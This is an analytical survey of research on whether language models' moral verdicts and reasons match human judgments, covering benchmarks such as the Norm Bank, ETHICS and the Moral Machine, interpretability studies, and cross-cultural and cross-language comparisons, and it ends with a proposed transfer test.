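Alizadeh and colleagues ran the most direct test. Besides ETHICS, they used 2,024 of the Norm Bank's yes/no claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their algorithm, which works without human labels, matched at least 81% of the recorded answers with every model. They then trained models on either the algorithm's labels or the human ones. The algorithm's labels gave slightly better results for three of the four models.

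Human labels on this scale therefore taught the models little they could not already supply. This counts strongly against the idea that models trained on general text lack moral knowledge. But Delphi scored 98% on yes/no items, far above 81%. Some of that lead probably came from learning patterns specific to the dataset, such as its odd-sounding reversed rules. Training on the Norm Bank is still the best way to predict its labels, but this is a much weaker claim than the one the developers made.

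The textbook did better on human rights. Alizadeh and colleagues reused the 8,094 statements from Delphi's audit. The base models got 12.0% wrong on average, and the chat versions got 9.9% wrong. The algorithm lowered the error rate to 4.1%, but Delphi's had been 1.3%. As with Delphi, some answers counted as errors may accurately describe the world.

None of this gives a score for the leading models of 2026 on the Norm Bank, though the models of 2025 already matched over 90% of the short ETHICS labels. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) introduces a newer collection of Reddit dilemmas than Scruples, with 22,451 posts from July to December 2024. The posts are later than the training data of the GPT models tested, so those models could not have memorised the votes. Each post has a consensus score, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity, which lets researchers separate a model's mistakes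 from disagreement among forum users.

A model no longer seems to need a million explicit examples to predict common verdicts. Chat models still learn from human judgments through feedback, but Alizadeh and colleagues' base models had not had that training, so they must have learned most of these verdicts from text. Researchers still need collected judgments to check a model, and probably to teach it the views of people who wrote little of its training text.

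### Advice that raters prefer to an expert's

People also rate models' moral explanations highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without telling them who or what wrote each one. They rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by people.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder, 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier part of the research, participants had also slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations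 to those of ordinary people.

The preprint concluded that language models have in some respects "achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Scientific American quotes that conclusion but also cites the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who advises skepticism about such results because the column's questions are so difficult. The published title refers only to perceived expertise, which is a weaker claim.

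Raters may also have been responding to the writing. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this objection to Aharoni and colleagues, whose human answers came from undergraduates. Appiah writes much better than most undergraduates, so clumsy prose cannot explain Dillion and colleagues' result. But style could still have favored the chat model, which was trained extensively to produce answers that raters like, while Appiah writes his column for newspaper readers. The experiment shows that people find the model's advice persuasive, which matters for how much influence it will have, but not that the advice is right, because the raters had no answer key and may share the model's mistakes.

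### Cases in which someone has already selected the facts

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 evaluations of language models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, usually from crowdworkers or experts. Only 27 assessed the quality of the model's reasoning, and three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. None checked whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

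Snoswell and colleagues' main complaint is that, with one possible exception, every evaluation used scenarios in which the writer had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Someone who writes "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat" has decided that the meat's age and the dog's owner matter, and has left out the weather and the colour of the bowl. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the rest. The figure is rhetorical, but an adviser or an autonomous program does have to identify the relevant facts before it can judge a situation.

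Agreement on such cases is weak evidence of competence because a system could achieve it without being competent. It could have seen the test and its answers during training, since 66 of the 69 evaluations used fixed datasets, many of them public. It could rely on words such as "stole" and "lied", which writers use when they have already judged the act. It could also have learned what people say without learning why. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares such a system to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. We would not call that program good at mathematics, because it would repeat people's errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller.

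The comparison with mathematics holds only if a person's moral answer can be wrong in the way a sum can. Snoswell and colleagues themselves doubt that most hard moral questions have one correct answer. They would rather judge a model by whether its verdicts stay within the range that reasonable people accept, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are understandable.

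### The reversal in Kilov and colleagues' experiments

Kilov and colleagues tested directly how much the selection of facts helps. They gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 five tasks for each story: list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each matters, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Raters compared two answers to the same story and chose the better one on each task.

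The researchers analysed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a skill score β. The probability that raters prefer system *i* to system *j* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

The score for ordinary people is fixed at 0, so a model with a score of 0.33 would win against them 58% of the time.

The first experiment used 12 stories from published datasets, including Moral Stories, and 590 raters. No model did significantly worse than people on any task, and four of the six did better at identifying relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new stories and 586 raters. The researchers removed morally loaded words from these stories and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Three models did significantly worse than people at identifying relevant features, and none did better.

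| Identifying relevant features | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 |

By the formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of beating the human answers fell from 53% to 41%, a real but moderate drop. On two of the other tasks, giving reasons and reaching conclusions, the models did about as well as people on the new stories.

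The human standard was also high because the researchers kept the best of four to six human answers to each published story, but used each model's first answer. They recruited people in the same way for the second experiment, so some of the change could come from the different set of selected answers and from the raters, who now lived mostly in Britain rather than North America. Twelve stories is a small sample, and newer models may do better. Even so, the result fits the suspicion that published stories make the task easier.

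Professional philosophers also wrote answers to the new stories, and raters did not prefer them to ordinary people's answers on any task. Either philosophical training does not improve answers about everyday cases, or untrained raters cannot recognise the improvement. The second explanation would also make the models' scores harder to interpret, because the same kind of raters produced them.

### Verdicts that change with irrelevant details

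If a model judges a case by its morally relevant facts, adding an irrelevant one should not change its verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested this on 500 Norm Bank situations in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). Before the question, they inserted a short story about something pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a picnic or a foul smell. They used GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

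The stories changed the probabilities of the verdicts by 6 to 48 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of story. The largest change was in Google's Gemma-3-4B, where unpleasant stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" by 48 points. On 250 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, the changes reached 28 points, but their direction varied by model.

Shaw and colleagues also used a dataset based on Gert's ten rules, in which a model chooses between two actions, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. In clear cases like this one, unpleasant stories lowered one small model's probability of choosing the right action by 30 percentage points compared with no story. Compared with a neutral story, however, the drop was at most 9 points for any model. Much of the effect therefore came from having extra text in the prompt, which is still a fault but looks more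 like confusion than a response to the story's mood.

Relevant facts can also affect a model's decisions differently when the model must infer them. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave 14 models everyday dilemmas that either stated a person's gender and race or required the model to infer them from a logic puzzle. With the puzzle, decisions against that person's interests became 4.4 points more common, while decisions in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The shift remained when the researchers counted only puzzles the models had solved correctly. They attribute it to stated labels resembling fairness tests, which the models have been trained to handle. Solving any puzzle first might also disturb a model's judgment, though that alone would not obviously push decisions in one direction.

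### The same verdict on different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models give for their verdicts. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each of 500 items selected from the five parts of ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the annotators' majority verdict on 88 to 89% of the items, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

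For three parts of the dataset, people and models also chose their grounds from a fixed list. For commonsense morality, the list contained ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect, and an annotator could tick several. The researchers measured overlap between two sets of ticks, *A* and *B*, with the Jaccard index:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one person ticks harm and respect and another ticks harm and promises, they share one principle out of three, so J is 0.33.

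One item pairs the question "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" with the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected the excuse, but two of the annotators marked it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it morally wrong. This pattern was common among excuses. Annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, whereas the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. Respect also came up more often in the models' answers than in people's, and promises came up much less often.

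Machidon and colleagues conclude that agreement on verdicts can conceal different moral priorities. Their figures suggest a more moderate reading, because annotators often disagreed about the reasons too. The last column below shows the overlap between annotators and models divided by the overlap among annotators.

| Grounds | Among annotators | Among leading models | Annotators and all models | Ratio |
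|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 | 0.83 |
| Excuses: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 | 0.89 |
| Excuses: main reason | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 | 0.85 |
| Justice: main reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.89 |

The overlap between a model's reasons and a person's was thus 83 to 89% of the overlap between two people's reasons. The models' reasons were more alike than those of the five annotators, even though the models came from three competing companies and the annotators had similar Central European backgrounds. If many people consult such models, they will hear a narrower range of moral reasons than they would from their neighbours, even when the verdicts are the same.

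The difference over excuses could also arise because the form offered "morally wrong" and "irrelevant" as options, and stealing a car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll. The models may have interpreted the question as a request for the most striking fact.

### What "moral" components respond to

A model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reaches a verdict, so some researchers look inside the model for components that affect its answers to moral questions. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked what such components respond to. A prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns morality, asks for a judgment of conduct, and contains the word "morally", and a component could be responding to any of the three.

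The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by one to three word-pieces, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some pairs differ morally, others differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and a third group describes good and bad things without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 passed. The researchers then tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

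They mainly studied attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words in a sentence to later ones. To measure a head's effect, the researchers copied its output from one version of a pair into the model's processing of the other version and recorded how much the answer shifted. They had already identified ten heads in each model that strongly affected moral answers, and they calculated what share of the total effect of all heads came from those ten. Suppose the ten account for 4 units out of 10 on moral pairs and 2 out of 5 on pairs about manners and other norms. The raw effect is twice as large for morality, but the share is 40% in both cases, so the ratio of the shares is 1 and the heads are not specific to morality.

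The actual ratio was 1.00, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.07. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, it was 0.90, so the "moral" heads mattered slightly more for other norms than for moral ones. They still matter for moral verdicts. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. Liga and colleagues also examined features, which are patterns of activity that a separate program extracts from a model. The features that seemed moral mostly detected the word "morally" or "ethically".

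The models nevertheless contain information about which standard applies. When asked what a phrase was a matter of, they ranked the annotators' category first 81 to 92% of the time. Removing part of this information weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

These models therefore use largely the same machinery to judge a theft and a rude remark. The Norm Bank similarly puts cruelty and bad manners in one negative class. This overlap does not show that the models lack moral understanding, because human moral judgment may work the same way. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether moral judgment is a separate faculty or one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct. The largest model studied had 14 billion parameters, and bigger ones may be organised differently.

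### The case for measuring agreement

Critics of verdict-matching usually want a moral adviser or an agent that can be trusted to act. But agreement with people's verdicts is the right measure for someone who only wants to predict what people will think of an action. Delphi's developers gave prediction as their purpose, and a prediction is no less accurate because the model reached it in an unfamiliar way.

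Recent models do very well by that standard. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 rated how appropriate people would find 555 everyday scenarios, and its ratings explained 89% of the variation in the average human ratings. Individual people were less accurate because their own opinions pulled their ratings away from the average.

The measure of agreement has to fit the purpose. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research by Matthew Grizzard and colleagues, who compared two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people. The correlation was high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of 60 situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. Correlation misses such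 errors. If people rate three acts 2, 3 and 4 and a model rates them 1, 3 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1. The model has ranked the acts correctly but exaggerated the differences, which would matter to anyone using it to decide how severe a penalty should be.

Defenders of agreement can also question whether people's stated reasons are a good standard. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions and people construct their reasons afterwards. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics dispute how sound such experiments are. People seldom mention a smell when they explain their behavior. If their explanations are often unreliable, a model that fails to reproduce them may have missed very little. Rawls's 1951 procedure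 also required principles to match the judges' verdicts, not the reasons they would give.

Flaws in the tests may also explain poor results on reasoning. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, scored models' essays on moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, and leading models covered only 60 to 75% of the points. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the checklists instead, and those by three leading models contained 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' items were more specific than the benchmark's instructions allowed. After GPT-5.4 rewrote those items and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average essay score rose from 71% to 89%. Those two models had also written some of the essays, but their scores rose about as much as the other models' did. Lazar also co-wrote the review of 69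 evaluations and the experiments with buried facts, so the disagreement is not between opposing groups of researchers.

The correction is fair, but the new test seems too easy to show much skill. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A long list of generic considerations will include most of what a philosopher mentions, and more general checklist items are easier to satisfy. Kilov and colleagues found that models were weak at noticing what matters in a particular story, which is a different ability from listing considerations that could matter.

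A model's reasons matter when someone relies on it in situations that nobody has tested, because two systems that agree on old cases can disagree on new ones. Researchers can test for such differences without trusting anybody's explanation. In the toll-booth case, they could change the excuse to "No because I borrowed this car." A system that rejected the first excuse as irrelevant to the toll should reject the new one too, while a system that reacted only to the theft might accept it.

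## Testing for a shared core across cultures and languages

Most of the human judgments in the tests so far came from a few countries, especially the United States, so a model's success in matching them provides little evidence of a universal core. Jiang and colleagues still hope, in their 2025 article on Delphi, that "it may be possible to teach moral universals to AI systems". They base this hope on research about people from comparative law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy, not on Delphi's results.

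Societies can agree about morality to different degrees. They may give the same verdict on a particular act. They may rank acts in the same order but draw the line between acceptable and wrong in different places. Or they may share only general themes, such as the value of family loyalty. Since Delphi returns verdicts on particular acts, agreement on themes would help it least.

### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

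The anthropological evidence covers the widest range of societies. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere regard seven kinds of behaviour as good.

The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies from an archive of anthropologists' reports published between 1704 and 2009. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant, and all three discussed their differences. Of the resulting 962 observations, 961 were positive.

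| Behaviour | Positive observations | Societies with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping family | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing a disputed resource | 17 | 9 (15%) |

The one negative observation concerns the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one report, admired open theft as a show of dominance. Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk valued respect for property.

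On average, the records showed only 4.4 of the seven values per society. Curry and colleagues attribute many of the gaps to sparse records, which is plausible because societies with more paragraphs in the records tended to show more of the values. The study is therefore better evidence that hardly any society condemns these behaviours than that every society praises them all.

Even so, the societies agree only on themes. The phrase "property rights" alone was enough for the coders to record a positive observation. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies differed considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own one another. A society with slavery and a society without it can both value respect for property, but they would disagree about whether it is right to help a slave escape. The coders also counted revenge as reciprocity, so the same category covers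 repaying a loan and avenging an injury. Calling an act "brave", like calling it "murder", already judges it, so people who agree that bravery is good can still disagree about whether a particular act was brave or reckless.

The study could not test whether societies rank the seven values alike, because it recorded only whether each value was present. The researchers had the impression that rankings differed. Family seemed to come before the group in some societies and after it in others, and the duty of revenge seemed overwhelming in one place but secondary to group solidarity elsewhere. A man whose brother has robbed a neighbour has to choose between two of these values, and two societies that hold both could disagree about what he should do.

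In a comment printed with the article, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that morality includes more than cooperation. He doubted that any culture is indifferent to sexual behaviour or to what happens to a relative's corpse, and suggested that people anywhere would object to an unprovoked punch in the face. If he is right, a rule against unprovoked hitting is another candidate for a universal core. Sex is a weaker candidate, because every society could have rules about it but the rules could all differ.

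An older survey, which Curry and colleagues list in their supplement, comes closer to showing agreement on verdicts. Its researchers asked people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia how serious various antisocial offences were and how severely the authorities should punish them. They reported a general consensus on how far to tolerate each act and on how the offences ranked. But the survey covered only six countries, and a list of antisocial offences probably consists mainly of acts that most people condemn.

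### Laws against killing

For comparative law, Jiang and colleagues cite a 2009 article in which the legal scholar John Mikhail asks whether the prohibition of homicide is universal. The evidence is criminal law, so one would count legal systems rather than people's judgments. "Homicide" means any killing of a human being, justified or not, so a universal prohibition would be a real discovery.

But every legal system also allows exceptions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) note in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* that every culture prohibits at least some form of homicide, but cultures disagree about which forms are wrong. They differ over what counts as self-defence or provocation and over which crimes deserve execution. The legal evidence thus supports a shared theme, that killing a person needs a justification. It probably also supports a shared verdict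 on plain cases, such as killing a neighbour for his money, but it gives much less support to shared verdicts on disputed killings.

Legal systems are also not independent of one another. Many countries took much of their criminal law from Britain or France, so dozens of similar codes may go back to a few decisions in London and Paris. Curry and colleagues studied societies that anthropologists had selected to reduce this problem. Laws also record what lawmakers decided, which may not match what most people in the country think.

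### The same ranking in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues studied verdicts directly, using the answers of 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website, in ten languages and 42 countries, to three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, pulling a switch diverts the trolley away from five workers, and it kills one other worker instead. In Footbridge, pushing a large man into the trolley's path kills him but saves the five. In Loop, pulling the switch also diverts the trolley towards one worker, but the trolley would still reach the five if that worker's body did not stop it. Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi the Switch and Footbridge cases.

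On average across countries, 81% of participants chose the sacrifice in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, which is strong evidence of a shared ranking, at least for these three acts. Delphi's outputs are consistent with this ranking, since it labels pulling the switch acceptable but not pushing the man.

The verdicts varied much more. Participants in China and Japan were far less willing to make the sacrifice than those in the United States. On average, 51% favoured pushing the man in Footbridge, but countries differed so widely that the majority must have favoured it in some and opposed it in others.

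Two countries can rank the cases in the same order and still reach different verdicts. Suppose 90%, 80% and 60% of people in one country approve of the sacrifice in the three cases, and 60%, 45% and 30% do in another. The majorities disagree about Loop and Footbridge. A model that had learned the first country's majority verdicts would therefore be wrong about two of the three cases in the second, even if it ranked all three correctly.

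Awad and colleagues found that approval of sacrificing one person to save several was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships. For the Switch dilemma, the correlation was 0.67 across the 23 countries with data. They suggest that approving of such sacrifices makes people look untrustworthy, so people who would struggle to replace their friends avoid approving. If so, countries may differ partly in what people are willing to say, although the researchers think social pressure could also change what people believe.

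The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. Like Santy and colleagues' volunteers, they may be more alike than their countries' populations are. But the shared ranking also has some support from an earlier survey with random samples of 1,000 people, which found that participants in the United States, China and Russia preferred the sacrifice in Switch to the one in Loop.

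The 2018 Moral Machine study analysed about 40 million decisions from its website's main game, which asked whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Worldwide, participants tended to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the countries fell into three broad clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. This difference can reverse the decision when two preferences conflict, as when the car must hit either one child or two elderly people.

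### Accidents, and a dispute about how much intuitions vary

Societies also differ in which facts they treat as relevant. Most people judge an accidental wrong less harshly than an intentional one, but Awad and colleagues note that the importance of this distinction varies and that it disappears in some small-scale societies. This is a bigger problem for a model than a difference in strictness. A model trained on American judgments would learn to excuse someone who took another person's bag by mistake, and in a society that judges mainly by the outcome, it would make the same kind of error about every accident.

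The articles that Jiang and colleagues cite as evidence of moral similarity include one whose title asks whether some cultures are more "mind-minded" in their moral judgments than others.

Philosophers disagree about how much such variation there is. In 2021 Joshua Knobe reviewed experiments on philosophical intuitions, people's immediate judgments about imagined cases, and concluded that these intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery replied in 2023 that demographic differences are real and that Knobe had misdescribed the research. Jiang and colleagues cite Knobe's conclusion as something experimental philosophers have shown. They list the reply among works that question the competence of participants in such experiments, but the reply mainly disputes Knobe's claim of stability.

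The dispute is partly about what counts as stable, and the trolley results could support either side. The direction in which a given change to a case shifts people's judgments is remarkably consistent across groups, but the share of people who approve of a given act is not. A system that gives verdicts needs that share to be stable. Much of the research is also about other subjects, such as knowledge or the reference of names, so a general conclusion about intuitions might not hold for moral ones.

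### Predicting moral attitudes country by country

If people share only part of their morality, a good model should reflect where they differ. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models with two international surveys. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable 19 kinds of behaviour are, including divorce, bribery and political violence. A Pew Research Center survey asked people in 39 countries whether eight behaviours are morally acceptable.

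For most models, the researchers measured how much more probability the model assigned to a sentence such as "In Peru, divorce is ethical" than to the same sentence with "unethical". They asked OpenAI's newer chat models for a rating between −1 and 1. They then correlated the models' scores with the survey averages.

| Model | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
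| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |

Newer models may well do better. But even a high correlation would not show that a model captures how countries differ, because the calculation pools all topics and all countries. Suppose the survey scores are −0.9 for stealing and 0.3 for divorce in country A, and −0.8 and −0.1 in country B. A model that gives both countries the same ratings, −0.8 for stealing and 0.1 for divorce, would have a correlation of 0.96 with the survey, even though its ratings reflect only that people condemn stealing more than divorce. Testing whether a model captures the differences requires correlating the scores across countries for a single topic.

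The largest errors, averaged over all the models, were for political violence (0.95), suicide (0.92), stealing (0.84), accepting a bribe (0.80) and a man beating his wife (0.78), on a scale from −1 to 1. Euthanasia and the death penalty had some of the smallest errors, at 0.38 and 0.36. These differences may come from the scale rather than from how well the models capture attitudes to each topic. Most countries rate stealing close to −1. A program that answered 0 to everything would be off by 0.9 for an act rated −0.9, but by only 0.2 for an act rated −0.2. The topics with the largest errors may therefore mostly be the acts that people condemn most strongly, which are also among the better candidates for a universal core.

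The survey averages are also flawed because the researchers entered missing and "don't know" answers as 0, although the World Values Survey's scale runs from 1 to 10. If a fifth of a country's respondents give no answer and the rest average 5, the country's average drops to 4, so countries where many people decline to answer look stricter than they are.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five small, older models reflect which topics divide countries. In the World Values Survey, the variance of countries' scores on a topic averaged 0.075, but in the models' scores it was only 0.004 to 0.021. These figures are hard to compare, because a difference in log-probability is not on the same scale as a survey answer. It is more telling that the topics on which a model's scores varied most between countries were not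 reliably the ones on which countries disagree, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Such a model would therefore be a poor substitute for a survey in finding which moral questions countries agree on.

### The same dilemmas in several languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the same dilemmas to 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English datasets, including ETHICS, and one Chinese dataset. They also used UniMoral, whose judgments came from native speakers of each language.

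The scores below are averages on UniMoral, by weighted F1, which differs from macro-F1 in giving common labels more weight than rare ones.

| Language | Match with native speakers' judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues point out that neither translation nor English labels can explain this gap, since each language had its own native judgments. Chinese had no advantage on the Chinese dataset either. Russian scored highest there, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish slightly lower.

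The Hindi score is so low that moral disagreement is unlikely to be the main cause. On a test with two equally common labels, tossing a coin scores 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores 0.33. A model with purely American values would probably do better than that, since Americans and Hindi speakers surely agree about many acts. Some of the models may have struggled to understand Hindi or fallen back on one answer. The reasoning they wrote in Hindi was also shorter. Part of the gap could come from disagreement among the native speakers, because the majority view of a divided group is harder to predict.

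The reasons varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the explanations of Qwen3.5-27B, their most accurate model. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where the model reasoned most often about duties. The researchers take this as a sign that models apply the same abstractions in every language rather than adopting the outlook of its speakers. However, the classification is coarse, and other models may reason differently.

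When a model's verdict changes with the language, the cause could be the language of the story or the language in which the model reasons. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) separated the two by having nine models judge stories in all four combinations of English and Chinese, such as an English story with Chinese reasoning. The study used 847 stories from r/AmItheAsshole and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese dataset.

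Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*. With E for English and C for Chinese, the effect of the reasoning language is

½ ( |Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)| )

Suppose a model blames the narrator in 45% of stories when both the story and the reasoning are in English, 38% when only the reasoning is in Chinese, 42% when only the story is in Chinese, and 34% when both are. Switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the rate by 7 points for English stories and 8 points for Chinese stories, an average effect of 7.5 points. Switching the story to Chinese lowers it by 3 points with English reasoning and 4 points with Chinese reasoning, an average effect of 3.5 points.

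The measured averages were similar, at 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story's language. These figures understate how many verdicts changed, because a switch from blame to approval cancels out a switch the other way. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model blamed the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

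This does not prove that a model has a separate Chinese morality when it reasons in Chinese. The model was told to be a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese, so it could have been imitating a Chinese person as well as changing language. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which bilingual people judged dilemmas differently in a foreign language, so a change in judgment between languages does not by itself set models apart from humans.

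In both datasets, the models were more lenient than people. On the Reddit stories, the 13 models that Li and colleagues tested in matching languages blamed the narrator 39.6% of the time on average, compared with 53.6% for the forum. On the Chinese stories, the figures were 29.7% for the models and 50% for people. Because the leniency appears in both datasets, it probably comes from how companies train the models rather than from either culture.

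### Why agreement across languages is ambiguous

A future model might give the same moral verdicts in every language because people everywhere share those verdicts and the model learned them from each language's texts. Or it might have learned its verdicts mostly from English text, which is usually the largest part of the training data, and apply them in other languages too. Later training on human feedback may strengthen this effect if much of that feedback is also in English.

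If English and Hindi speakers agree on 80 of 100 acts, a model that gives the English speakers' verdicts in both languages will be consistent on all 100 acts but match Hindi speakers on only 80. A model that has correctly learned what each group thinks will match both groups on all 100 acts but give the same answer in both languages on only 80. The two models differ only on the 20 disputed acts. Anyone who took consistency as a sign of universal morality would prefer the first model, even though it is less accurate.

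Agreement between models from different countries is ambiguous for a similar reason. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models from Western and Chinese developers. It found that the models distinguish internally between care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that this structure arises from training on ordinary text, before any training as an assistant. But Chinese developers also train their models on a great deal of English. Models that all distinguish loyalty from fairness could also still disagree about which matters more.

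Disagreement between languages is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a real difference between communities, the model's poor grasp of a language, or a prompt that invites role-play. Farid and colleagues' results suggest that weak language skills account for much of the disagreement, at least in open models of this size.

### A transfer test

A better test would train a model on one society's judgments and measure how well it predicts another's. Both societies would judge the same set of acts, and people from each would write half the descriptions so that neither society's concerns dominate. The wording should be neutral, with "killed" instead of "murdered". Enough people in each society should judge every act in their own language to show how divided they are, and researchers should keep each person's answer. The ratings that Santy and colleagues collected in 87 countries are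 a start, but they cover only contested acts and are sparse outside the English-speaking countries.

The researchers would then make three versions of one model, the first with no training on moral judgments, the second trained on society A's judgments, and the third on society B's. All three would predict B's judgments of new acts, without being told which society the judgments come from. Otherwise a model could use what it has read about B's customs. If a₀, a_A and a_B are the three accuracies, the share of the possible improvement that A's judgments supply is

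T = (a_A − a₀) / (a_B − a₀)

A value of 1 means that A's judgments predict B's as well as B's own do. A value of 0 means that they do not help, and a negative value means that they make the predictions worse. The following figures are invented.

| Type of act | No training | Trained on A | Trained on B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 70% | 90% | 92% | 0.91 |
| Food and dress | 60% | 62% | 85% | 0.08 |
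| Accidental harm | 65% | 60% | 85% | −0.25 |

With these results, theft would be a good candidate for a universal core, customs of food and dress would not, and A's way of judging accidents would be wrong for B. The average accuracy of the model trained on A, about 71%, would not show these differences. Gert's ten rules would be one convenient way to sort the acts into types. About 400 acts of each type would be enough to distinguish 90% accuracy from 85% with reasonable confidence.

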